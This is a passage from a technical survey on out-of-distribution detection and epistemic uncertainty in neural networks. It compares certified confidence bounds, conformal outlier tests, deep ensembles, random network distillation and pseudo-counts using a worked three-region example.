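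Suppose foreign inputs spread evenly over the three regions, and the network outputs 0.70 at A, 0.75 at B and 0.50 at C, as the maximum-likelihood classifier did. The confidence is then:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda=0.0025$ | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With $\lambda=1$, B and C look equally foreign to two decimal places. If only one input in 400 is foreign, B looks slightly more familiar than A. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't change these numbers, because the weight depends only on densities.

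The proof covers inputs far from all the training data. Each density is a mixture of Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in the foreign mixture at least twice as wide as any in the familiar one. The familiar density therefore falls off faster with distance, so the uniform guess dominates far enough out. For example, in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, a familiar Gaussian with spread 1 and a foreign Gaussian with spread 2 and the same centre have equal densities about 75.4 units from that centre. With $\lambda=1$, the weight $w$ falls from almost 1 at 75 units to almost 0 at 76. Typical familiar samples lie about 55 units from the centre.

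Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance from the nearest training example beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. The theorem doesn't cover points within that distance of even one training example, so it doesn't apply at B. The low confidence at B in the first row of the table comes from the assumed densities, not from the proof.

Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence throughout a ball around a given point. To test this, they took 200 images of random noise and surrounded each with the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11% for ten classes. They then searched these balls for images that other detectors would accept. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the search always found noise that an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score rated more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 image, but it never succeeded against CCU. The comparison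 favours CCU because the balls were chosen to be where its proof holds, but it shows how easily noise can fool the other scores.

### Low confidence around known outliers

Random noise is an easy case, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that CCU's bounds were too loose to be useful around real images when every pixel can change slightly. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's confidence.

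Suppose one unit of the network computes $2a-3b$, with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, and each input may change by up to 0.01. The output is largest when $a$ is largest and $b$ is smallest, which gives $2\times0.51-3\times0.19=0.45$. The smallest output is 0.35. Passing such intervals from layer to layer gives an upper bound on the final confidence for every image in the ball. The bound is always valid but can be loose, because it allows combinations of values that no single image produces.

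GOOD trains the network to make this upper bound small around each image in a large set of outliers. On CIFAR-10, each pixel may change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guarantees that no such change raises the confidence in any of the ten classes above 22.7%.

The choice of outliers affects how a detector treats rare familiar inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a set that still contained pictures from CIFAR-10's own classes. When they enforced the bound on every outlier, AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for ordinary training, because the network also became less confident on familiar images. They therefore enforced the bound only on the easiest 80% of outliers. Region B would be especially vulnerable. If 1% of the outliers resembled B, a perfect discriminator trained with equal total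 weight on familiar and foreign data would give inputs from B only a 28% chance of being in-distribution.

Interval bounds work best in shallow networks, which limits accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this with a method called ProoD. It uses CCU's mixture, but takes $w(x)$ from a small second network that separates familiar from foreign images. Only this network needs interval bounds, because even a completely certain classifier can't push the mixture above

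$$\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,w(x).$$

With ten classes and a weight of at most 0.2 throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most 0.28.

ProoD also gives low confidence far from the data. The second network's last hidden layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers, and all the weights applied to them are negative. As these numbers grow along a path away from the data, the network's output falls without limit and $w$ approaches zero. The proof requires at least one of these numbers to grow, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

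They add a constant $\Delta$ to the second network's output to avoid treating too many images as foreign. This has the same effect as setting $\lambda=e^{-\Delta}$. They try values from 0 to 6 and keep the one that works best on the training outliers. In the three-region example, $\Delta=0$, 3 and 6 correspond to the three rows of the table above, so the value tuned on outliers determines whether B looks foreign or more familiar than A.

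On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 94.99%, almost the same as an ordinary network's 95.01%. When the foreign images were house numbers, its AUROC was 0.983, and it was guaranteed to stay at or above 0.533 even if an adversary altered every foreign image as harmfully as possible. This guarantee is weak, since a detector that gave every image the same score would have an AUROC of 0.50 under any attack, but competing methods with similar accuracy have no guarantee at all. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, can give useful worst-case bounds on the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

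The guarantees for CCU, GOOD and ProoD are only upper limits on confidence. A classifier that assigned 50% confidence to every input would satisfy all of them, so none of them rules out rejecting a familiar but rare input.

### Conformal tests and the false-alarm rate

Conformal tests do limit the rejection of familiar inputs. They work with any score $s$ and need a calibration set, which consists of $n$ familiar examples $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that played no part in training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard form. The p-value of a new input is

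$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(X_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the test flags $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$. Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, ..., 20. A new input with a score of 25 gets a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, and a 5% test flags it. An input with a score of 19 gets 3/21, or 0.14, and passes.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the new input is familiar, its score and the $n$ calibration scores are equally likely to occur in any order. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the p-value is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Ties only make the test more cautious. The proof doesn't require the score to distinguish familiar inputs from foreign ones. Random scores would also satisfy the limit, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ they would detect only about 5% of foreign inputs.

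The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 20 calibration examples, the test flags any input that scores higher than all of them. Its false-alarm rate averages 4.8%, but about one calibration set in eight produces a rate above 10%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, though tests using them detect fewer outliers.

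*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration set usually make the test too cautious. With 99 calibration examples, five extreme outliers are enough to stop a 5% test from flagging any input less extreme than they are. The paper also warns that the false-alarm limit can fail if the outliers score lower than familiar inputs.

A test can reject or accept every input from region B and still stay within the 5% limit, because only 0.4% of familiar inputs come from B. Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, about four of them from B. A density score is higher at B than at A, so an input from B gets a p-value of about 5/1,000 and the 5% test rejects it. A single orthonormal certificate outputs zero at both A and B, so the same input ties with every calibration example, gets a p-value of 1 and is accepted. Both tests correctly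 flag C.

The p-value does not measure epistemic uncertainty either. As the calibration set grows, the p-value approaches the share of familiar inputs that score at least as high as $x$. With the density score, this share is 0.4% at B whether the model has learned from four examples there or 400.

Some applications instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure still keeps this rate within the limit on average, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of false alarms at all thresholds at once, assuming independent calibration examples from one distribution. Whether a detector may reject all of B under such a limit can depend on how common foreign inputs are. If it rejects all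 of B and also catches every foreign input, about 28% of its alarms are false when 1% of inputs are foreign, but 3.5% are false when 10% of inputs are foreign.

### Guarantees for a single region

A stronger guarantee would limit false alarms among the familiar inputs from B alone. The usual method ranks each input only against calibration examples from its own region, and it requires exchangeability within each region.

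In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) test objects that a detector has marked with boxes in street scenes and other photographs. They group the boxes by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. On the street scenes, a single 5% threshold for all boxes produced false-alarm rates between 0% and 36.6%, depending on the group. Ranking within groups, after removing a remaining trend with size, narrowed the range to 2.6–5.8%. On the other photographs, the same change raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93, because a single threshold did not separate unusual boxes from unusual objects. The guarantee is not exact in practice, because Lee and colleagues take their reference boxes from the detector's training images and treat boxes from the same image as independent.

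Their groups are large, but B has only four examples. Even using all four for calibration would leave the smallest possible p-value at 1/5, so a 5% test could never flag anything in B. Reaching 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples, and getting 19 from B would mean collecting about 4,800 examples overall.

In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) study this limit in factory inspection, where a system may have only four or eight pictures of a flawless product. With four pictures, the lowest usable false-alarm limit is 20%. Even that limit failed when they added noise to the test images but not to the calibration images, which breaks exchangeability. The false-alarm rate on one dataset rose to 34.1%.

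They also calculate how much evidence it takes to certify a threshold for a new product category. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ produces no false alarms in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most $\alpha$, this probability must be no more than 5%, which requires at least 14 trials for a limit of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. Each trial must be a whole product category, because more pictures of the same product provide little information about other products. With only three or four categories available for certification, all 960 configurations they tried fell back on a threshold that never raises an alarm. By the same calculation for individual inputs, if a detector correctly accepts all four inputs in B, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate there is below 53%.

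One can pool sparse regions with others, but what the guarantee covers then depends on how they are grouped. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) calibrates separately for each class its classifier predicts for an astronomical spectrum. With a 10% limit, it detected 99.7% of the rare anomalies. In the three-region example, however, the classifier predicts "positive" at both A and B, so this method would group B's four examples with A's thousand.

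Another option is to predict a region's threshold from other regions. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) does this for a related task, in which a classifier outputs a set of plausible labels. For ImageNet classes without calibration examples, it achieved 42% of the improvement of an ideal correction. But the classifier had learned these classes well, because they were well represented in the training data and the researchers had deleted only their calibration examples. When the researchers shifted the classifier's information about these classes by as much as they had measured for rare plant species, the improvement vanished. They also found that improvements are undetectable with fewer than about 35 test examples per class.

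A test cannot usefully limit false alarms at every single input, rather than within chosen regions, without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that the equivalent guarantee for prediction intervals is impossible in any meaningful sense without such assumptions, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes similar results for other targets. The same reasoning applies to outlier tests, because no finite calibration set can rule out that an input like C occurs once in a billion familiar cases. A test that must accept every possible familiar input 95% of the time must therefore accept C almost as often, so it can hardly detect anything.

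### Guarantees in reinforcement learning and robotics

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trial and error and visits some states only rarely during training. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) count these rare states as OOD, so under their definition a detector *should* flag region B. They train five networks to reconstruct each new state given the previous one, and use the reconstruction errors as scores.

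They claim to guarantee the detection rate for foreign transitions, which no conformal test above does. But they set the threshold using only transitions from the training environment, which carry no information about the errors on foreign ones. For a stated detection rate of 95%, their algorithm puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors on familiar transitions. With only one network, the detector would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. It would also catch 95% of foreign ones, provided that their errors are at least as large, but only because it flags nearly everything. The actual detector raises an alarm only if the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold, which reduces false alarms but can also reduce detection below 95%.

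The scores are more useful than this guarantee. Across four simulated environments, they separated familiar from altered or uncertain situations with an overall AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. For rarely visited states alone, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94. But that test compared common states with predictable outcomes to rare states with unpredictable ones, so it doesn't show whether the scores respond to sparse data or to randomness.

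*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes a more modest claim that follows from its assumptions. It treats a robot's whole run as one example and limits the probability that a successful run triggers any false alarm. Successive moments therefore need not be independent, but the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A sufficiently rare kind of successful run could still trigger an alarm every time.

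## Disagreement between models: ensembles and random network distillation

Ensembles and related methods are meant to measure how much a model has learned, which a limit on false alarms doesn't do. These methods train several networks, or several outputs of one network, and use their disagreement as the score. The predictions should agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

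For region B, the result depends on what makes the networks differ. If they differ only in their random starting weights, four training examples can remove the disagreement as completely as a thousand.

### Deep ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, define a deep ensemble as several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training goes through the data. For regression, the score is the variance of the networks' outputs. For classification, it is usually mutual information, with the $M$ networks in place of samples from a posterior:

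$$s(x)=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m p_m(x)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_m H\big(p_m(x)\big).$$

If two networks give a positive label probabilities of 90% and 10%, the score is 0.37 nats. If both give 50%, it is zero.

The simplest network for the three-region example has one layer, with one weight per region. Suppose each weight starts at a random value with variance 1, and training minimises the squared error on labels of 0 and 1. Only the examples in a region affect its weight. In every member of the ensemble, training moves A's weight to the average label in A, 0.70, and B's weight to the average label in B, 0.75, whatever their starting values. No example affects C's weight, so it keeps its starting value. The variance across the ensemble is therefore 0 at A and B, and 1 at C.

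### Random network distillation

Training many networks is expensive. Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues developed to help reinforcement-learning systems explore, needs only two. A predictor network $u$ learns to copy the $K$ outputs of a fixed random target network $g$ on the training inputs, without using any labels. The score is the predictor's remaining error:

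$$s(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2.$$

With the one-layer network, the predictor matches the target exactly at A and B. At C, the error is the difference between two independent random weights, so its expected square is 2.

These are the ensemble's values multiplied by two. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that the same relation holds for infinitely wide networks with many layers. The proof uses two measures of similarity between inputs. The first, $\kappa(x,x')$, is the covariance of a network's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ before training, across random starting weights. The second, $\Theta(x,x')$, is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In an infinitely wide network, $\Theta$ doesn't depend on the random weights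 and stays fixed during training. A network that starts as $f_0$ then converges to

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. All members of an ensemble share the labels, so the labels drop out of the variance:

$$\Sigma(x)=\kappa_{xx}-2\,\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\kappa_{Xx}+\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\kappa_{XX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}.$$

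This is why a method that never uses labels can match the ensemble. The RND error follows the same formula, except that it starts as the difference between two independent random networks, which doubles $\kappa$. The expected RND error is therefore twice the ensemble variance, but doubling every score changes neither AUROC nor FPR95. (One corollary in the paper omits the factor of two, although its proof includes it.)

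Zanger and colleagues also show that half the error of an RND model with $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ ensemble members. Both estimates are noisy when $K$ is small, because their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/K}$ times the true value. That is 71% for an ensemble of five ($K=4$) and 6% for RND with 512 outputs. In a small simulation with ten training points, the gap between the two methods shrank as the networks became wider.

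### The variance at a training input

Suppose $x$ is the $i$-th training input. Then $\Theta_{xX}$ is the $i$-th row of $\Theta_{XX}$, and multiplying it by $\Theta_{XX}^{-1}$ gives a row with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This row picks out the $i$-th entry of whatever it multiplies, so the formula becomes

$$\Sigma(x)=\kappa_{xx}-2\kappa_{xx}+\kappa_{xx}=0.$$

The score is zero at every training input, however many other examples there are and whatever their labels. (The repeated inputs in A and B make $\Theta_{XX}$ impossible to invert, but keeping one copy of each, with the average label, gives the same trained network.) Regions A and B therefore both score zero, whether A has 1,000 examples and B has four, or A has 100,000 and B has 400. As with the certificates, a score of zero is correct if the labels have no noise, but B's labels conflict.

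Real images are almost never identical, so the score at inputs between training examples matters too. Suppose that any two inputs in a region have a correlation of 0.9 under both kernels. The variance at a new input is then 0.124 after four examples and 0.100 after a thousand. The ensemble ranks B above A, but the difference is small. With label noise of variance 1, the correct Bayesian variances would be 0.311 and 0.101, a gap almost nine times as large.

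### Early stopping and finite networks

Networks rarely train until they converge, and stopping earlier brings the local count back. In the one-layer network, the $n$ examples in a region pull its weight towards their average label at a rate proportional to $n$. With learning rate $\eta$, the variance left after time $t$ is

$$e^{-2\eta t n}.$$

If $\eta t=0.1$, this is practically 0 at A, 0.45 at B and 1 at C. With 100 times the data, it is practically 0 at B too. The values for RND are twice as large.

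Stopping an ensemble's training early can thus give B an intermediate score, but the training schedule determines where the transition falls. With $\eta t=10$, a single example is enough to bring the score close to zero. The formula also assumes that the loss is summed over examples, but most training code averages it, which replaces the count $n$ with the region's share of the data. Unlike training for a fixed number of updates, training in small batches for a fixed number of passes compensates for this, because a dataset 100 times larger then produces 100 times as many updates.

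Another problem with classifiers is that their random starting outputs act as a prior that can be far too narrow. Suppose the members of a two-class ensemble have learned nothing, and their log-odds for the positive class vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. They all predict close to 50%, and their mutual information is about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.193 nats for C under the uniform prior. An undertrained ensemble can therefore disagree very little where it has learned the least.

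Finite networks also depart from the theorem because their features change during training, which changes the kernel. Zanger and colleagues say that how far their results apply to such networks is a significant open question. Their proofs also assume that each training step is infinitely small and uses the whole of a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the predictor usually keeps training as new data arrives.

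### Noise in the labels

The Bayesian variance from the second section, $s/(s+n)$, depends on the count because it allows for label noise of variance $s$. One way to bring noise into network training is to penalise changes to the weights. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\big)^2+\beta\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

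where $\theta_0$ contains the starting weights. They prove that a very wide network then converges to its starting function plus a correction, and that this correction is the mean prediction of a Gaussian process with label noise of variance $s=N\beta$.

That theorem concerns the mean prediction. An ensemble trained with the penalty still doesn't have the right variance. In the one-layer network, B's weight ends at a mixture of its starting value $w_0$ and the average label $\bar y$:

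$$w=\frac{s}{s+n}\,w_0+\frac{n}{s+n}\,\bar y.$$

Only $w_0$ differs between members, so the variance is $\big(s/(s+n)\big)^2$, the square of the correct value. With $s=1$, it is 0.04 at B instead of 0.2.

The missing part comes from the labels, which could have turned out differently. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) supply it by giving each member its own copy of the labels with added noise of variance $s$. This adds $ns/(s+n)^2$ to the variance, which is 0.16 at B and brings the total to exactly 0.2. They prove that this combination produces exact samples from the posterior for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The noise must stay fixed throughout a member's training, because noise redrawn on every pass would largely average out.

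| One-layer network, $s=1$ | Region A | Region B | Region C | B with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stopped at $\eta t=0.1$ | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty around each member's own start | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.000006 |
| The same penalty with noisy labels | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty around zero for all members | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

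The last row describes ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. If training converges, every member of the ensemble ends with the same weights, so their predictions agree everywhere, even at C.

The last column also assumes that $s$ stays at 1 as the dataset grows. In Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' objective, $s=N\beta$, so keeping $\beta$ fixed means assuming 100 times as much noise in a dataset 100 times as large. With $\beta=0.001$, the Bayesian variance at B is 0.2 for both sizes, so it measures density again. To preserve the dependence on the count, $\beta$ must be proportional to $1/N$.

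Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also estimate the variance without an ensemble. They train a few extra networks whose targets are the main eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and compute the variance from these networks' outputs. A simpler version leaves out one term and gives an upper bound on the variance. In the example, this bound is 0.36 at B and 0.002 at A, at most twice the correct values. So far they have tested the method only on a one-dimensional toy problem.

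### Random prior functions

In an ensemble, the initial weights are the starting point for training, and their randomness also acts as the prior. Osband and colleagues separate these roles by adding a fixed random network $p_k$ to each member, which then outputs $f_{\theta_k}(x)+p_k(x)$. Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$. Where there is data, $f_{\theta_k}$ learns to compensate for $p_k$. Elsewhere, the members' predictions continue to differ because their priors differ.

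This mainly helps in region C, where it ensures that members disagree and lets the user choose by how much. At B, members with enough capacity still fit the data and agree, as Osband and colleagues point out.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use an added random function for a different purpose. An ordinary ensemble of wide networks has no Bayesian interpretation, because $\kappa$ and $\Theta$ differ. All layers contribute to $\Theta$, but $\kappa$ includes only the last layer's contribution. He and colleagues add a random function that supplies the missing variance, so that the ensemble's variance becomes the exact posterior variance of a Gaussian process:

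$$\Theta_{xx}-\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}.$$

This is still zero at every training input, by the same substitution as before. It depends on the count only if one also models label noise, which He et al. do by adding noisy labels and a penalty.

The same is true of Bayesian RND, in which Zanger and colleagues replace the random target with a specially constructed one. In the infinite-width limit, the predictor's errors are then exact samples from the posterior, centred on zero. Their theory assumes noise-free labels, so A and B still score zero, but they describe the extension to noisy labels as straightforward. By the calculation above, that extension would require a penalty and a fixed noisy copy of the target's outputs for each training example. Coin-flip counting, which the next section covers, also gives each example its own random targets.

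Can a well-chosen prior replace the noisy labels? Multiplying the prior variance by five would raise the third row of the table from 0.04 to 0.2 at B, but also from 1 to 5 at C, while A would still be far too low. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove a general version of this. With noise and prior variances of 1, and $n_i$ examples expected in each of $d$ regions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to that of an ensemble with priors alone is on average at least

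$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+\bar n}{1+n_i},$$

where $\bar n$ is the average of the $n_i$. The result covers ensembles whose mean prediction is correct. The bound is zero if all regions have equally many examples, and about 4.5 nats for counts of 1,000, 4 and 0. Random priors are therefore least adequate when some regions are sparse and others are not.

### Resampling the data

Adding Gaussian noise to labels requires knowing how noisy the labels already are. Resampling, or bootstrapping, avoids this by training each ensemble member on a randomly reweighted version of the dataset. Jain and Bates draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every example a positive weight.

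If each member predicts the weighted share of positive labels, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.19 at B and 0.0145 at A, compared with 0.18 and 0.0145 in the Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior. With 100 times the data, B's value falls to 0.02, so resampling restores the dependence on the count.

Resampling fails if all four labels in B are positive. Every reweighting then gives a prediction of 1, so the standard deviation is zero, whereas the Bayesian value is 0.14. Resampling also can't create disagreement at C, where there are no data to resample. These two gaps are the reason to combine it with random priors.

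Jain and Bates prove that resampling gives the right mutual information as the dataset grows. In the example, their formula for large datasets reduces to $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the local count. This gives the correct 0.0005 nats for A, but it gives 0.125 for B instead of the exact 0.075, because four examples are too few for the approximation. The proof requires a smooth model that includes the true distribution and whose parameters the data can determine. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions.

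They then split the estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to random seeds. In their experiments, most of the estimate came from seeds, and ordinary deep ensembles captured that part. They regard this as a theoretical justification for deep ensembles, but their proof assumes a setting where the data completely determine the trained model, so seeds contribute nothing and the whole estimate comes from resampling. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the seeds' contribution has the right size, or that it falls correctly as the local count rises.

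MC dropout, a popular alternative to ensembles, is further from the Bayesian ideal. It trains one network while randomly switching off some of its units, then makes several predictions with different units switched off and measures how much they disagree. Osband and colleagues prove that, if the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the distribution of these predictions unchanged. A hundred copies of the three-region dataset would therefore give B the same score as a single copy.

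### Training on less data

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested whether ensembles become less uncertain as they get more data. They trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 200 to 40,000 images and measured their mutual information on test images. Mutual information fell with more data, as it should, from about 1,000 images upwards, but below that it rose with more data. With the smallest training sets, it also failed to distinguish correct predictions from mistakes.

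They also varied the size of the network, using fully connected networks with two hidden layers, from 64 and 32 units up to 4,096 and 2,048. On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data for each network size. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed for large networks trained on little data, which is the "hole" of the title. This happened with both ensembles and MC dropout.

When Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks with images of house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in the hole, meaning that the OOD images tended to get lower scores than the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, a result they could not explain.

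de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, retrained networks on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, keeping the proportions of the classes fixed. They used two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity, and repeated each experiment five times. They also compared two ways of calculating epistemic uncertainty. One is mutual information. In the other, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit, and the variation of the means across networks counts as epistemic.

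On CIFAR-10, whether uncertainty fell with more data depended on how it was calculated. For MC dropout and MC DropConnect, a variant that switches off individual weights, mutual information fell, but the logit-based estimates did not fall consistently. Ensembles of ten were the most consistent, with a correlation above 0.95 between their average uncertainty and their error rate across the seven training-set sizes.

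This result seems to conflict with the hole, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, within the range where Fellaji and Pennerath found uncertainty rising. The training schedules may explain part of the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through smaller datasets, so that networks with little data still trained fully. Fellaji and Pennerath used 200 passes for all their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, so those with 200 images made a two-hundredth as many updates as those with 40,000. As calculated above, undertrained classifiers can agree because they have all learned so little. But this doesn't obviously explain why larger networks disagreed less when trained on the same data. The studies also used different networks, and 500 was the only size below 1,000 that de Jong and colleagues tested.

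A high correlation with the error rate is also a fairly easy test to pass. De Jong and colleagues point out that total uncertainty would pass it too, so they ran a second experiment in which they randomly shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should hardly affect epistemic uncertainty. For ensembles trained from scratch, mutual information did well, as its correlation with the resulting errors was 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.015 on ImageNet. The aleatoric estimates did worse, increasing with the size of the training set on CIFAR-10 although the labels were no noisier.

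*Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared six uncertainty methods and a plain network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1 to 5,000 training images per class and five trials at each size. All the methods became more confident as the training set grew. With few images, most were well calibrated on the training images but poorly calibrated on test images, and their scores easily separated the two sets. This fits the theoretical result that uncertainty vanishes at the training inputs, however few there are. The support is only indirect, because the scores, entropy and maximum probability, don't isolate disagreement between models.

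Ensembles of five models were among the best calibrated methods in that comparison, but did less well at separating test images from OOD images in some settings. All the uncertainty methods separated them better with more training data.

In all three studies, the whole dataset shrinks at once, so the networks learn worse features everywhere. This differs from a sparse region in a large dataset, where a network that has seen 1,000 examples of A may have features that help it at B, or may apply what it learned about A to B too confidently.

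### Tests of the repairs

Predictions for single inputs can be identical with and without epistemic uncertainty, as with the coins in the second section, so they are a poor test of the repairs. But predictions for pairs of tosses differ. A model that assigns all its probability to a fair coin predicts that two tosses will match with probability 1/2, while a model that assigns equal probability to every rate of heads predicts 2/3, because the first toss is evidence about the second.

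Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore tested predictions for ten labels at once. On CIFAR-10, they averaged results over training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images. Ensembles with and without random priors predicted single labels about equally well, but those with priors were much better at joint predictions. Resampling gave no further benefit if the priors were well tuned, and training each member on only half of the images made predictions worse.

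The result changed when Dwaracherla and colleagues corrupted 25% of the labels in five of the ten classes. Priors alone hardly helped, while milder resampling, which kept 75% or 90% of the images, clearly improved the joint predictions. This agrees with their theorem that resampling matters most when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. Uneven data should have the same effect, but these experiments varied only the noise.

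### When the members are too similar

All these methods need members that start out different. De Jong and colleagues tested an ensemble without this difference by fine-tuning three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were much smaller than for networks trained from scratch, and their correlation with the error rate across training-set sizes fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Their correlation with errors from shuffled labels rose from 0.31 to 0.99. The members of such an ensemble barely disagree before fine-tuning, so a low score may only mean that they started from the same pretrained weights.

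Different starting weights aren't always enough either. The 2026 paper *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* studies neural networks that make predictions about graphs, such as road networks. It finds that independently trained members converge to very similar predictions, even under covariate shift, where their errors grow. In that setting, the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%. On a traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty achieved a better log loss, so the ensemble's members agreed on predictions that should have been more uncertain.

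Mutual information is also a coarse measure when each member is very confident. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that when the aleatoric estimate is low, some epistemic estimates are impossible. For example, if ten members are each almost certain of their answer, the mutual information is close to 0 when they all agree and about 0.33 nats when one gives a different answer, with nothing in between. Such an ensemble can't represent the small differences in uncertainty between a region with 40 examples and one with 400.

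## Scores that measure the amount of data or the remaining error

Disagreement between networks reflects the number of nearby training examples only if the networks differ in the right way. Some methods estimate this number directly, so their scores place region B between A and C by construction. Other methods estimate the predictions' remaining error. These can reveal mistakes even where data is plentiful, which no count can do, but they need additional data or labels.

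### Turning a density into a count

Counting is easy if inputs repeat exactly, but photographs almost never do. Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem early, because they wanted systems to seek out unfamiliar states, and a video game has too many possible screens to count. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed the pseudo-count, which estimates the local count even when no two inputs are identical.

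Their method records the density $\rho$ that a model gives an input, trains the model on that input once more, and records the new density $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A density alone doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but one more example changes it less when the dataset is larger. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works out the pseudo-count formula for a simple model that starts every category with a count of one. In the three-region example, this model gives B a probability of 5/1,007, which rises to 6/1,008 after another example from B. From these two probabilities, the formula gives B a pseudo-count of exactly 5, which is its four examples plus the starting count of one. The pseudo-count is 1,001 at A and 1 at C. With 100 times the data, B's pseudo-count rises to 401, although its probability only falls from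 about 0.5% to about 0.4%.

Few powerful density models meet the formula's requirements. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) list three requirements in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*: the densities must be normalised, the density of an input must rise whenever the model trains on it again, and the model must train exactly once on each example, which rules out ordinary batches.

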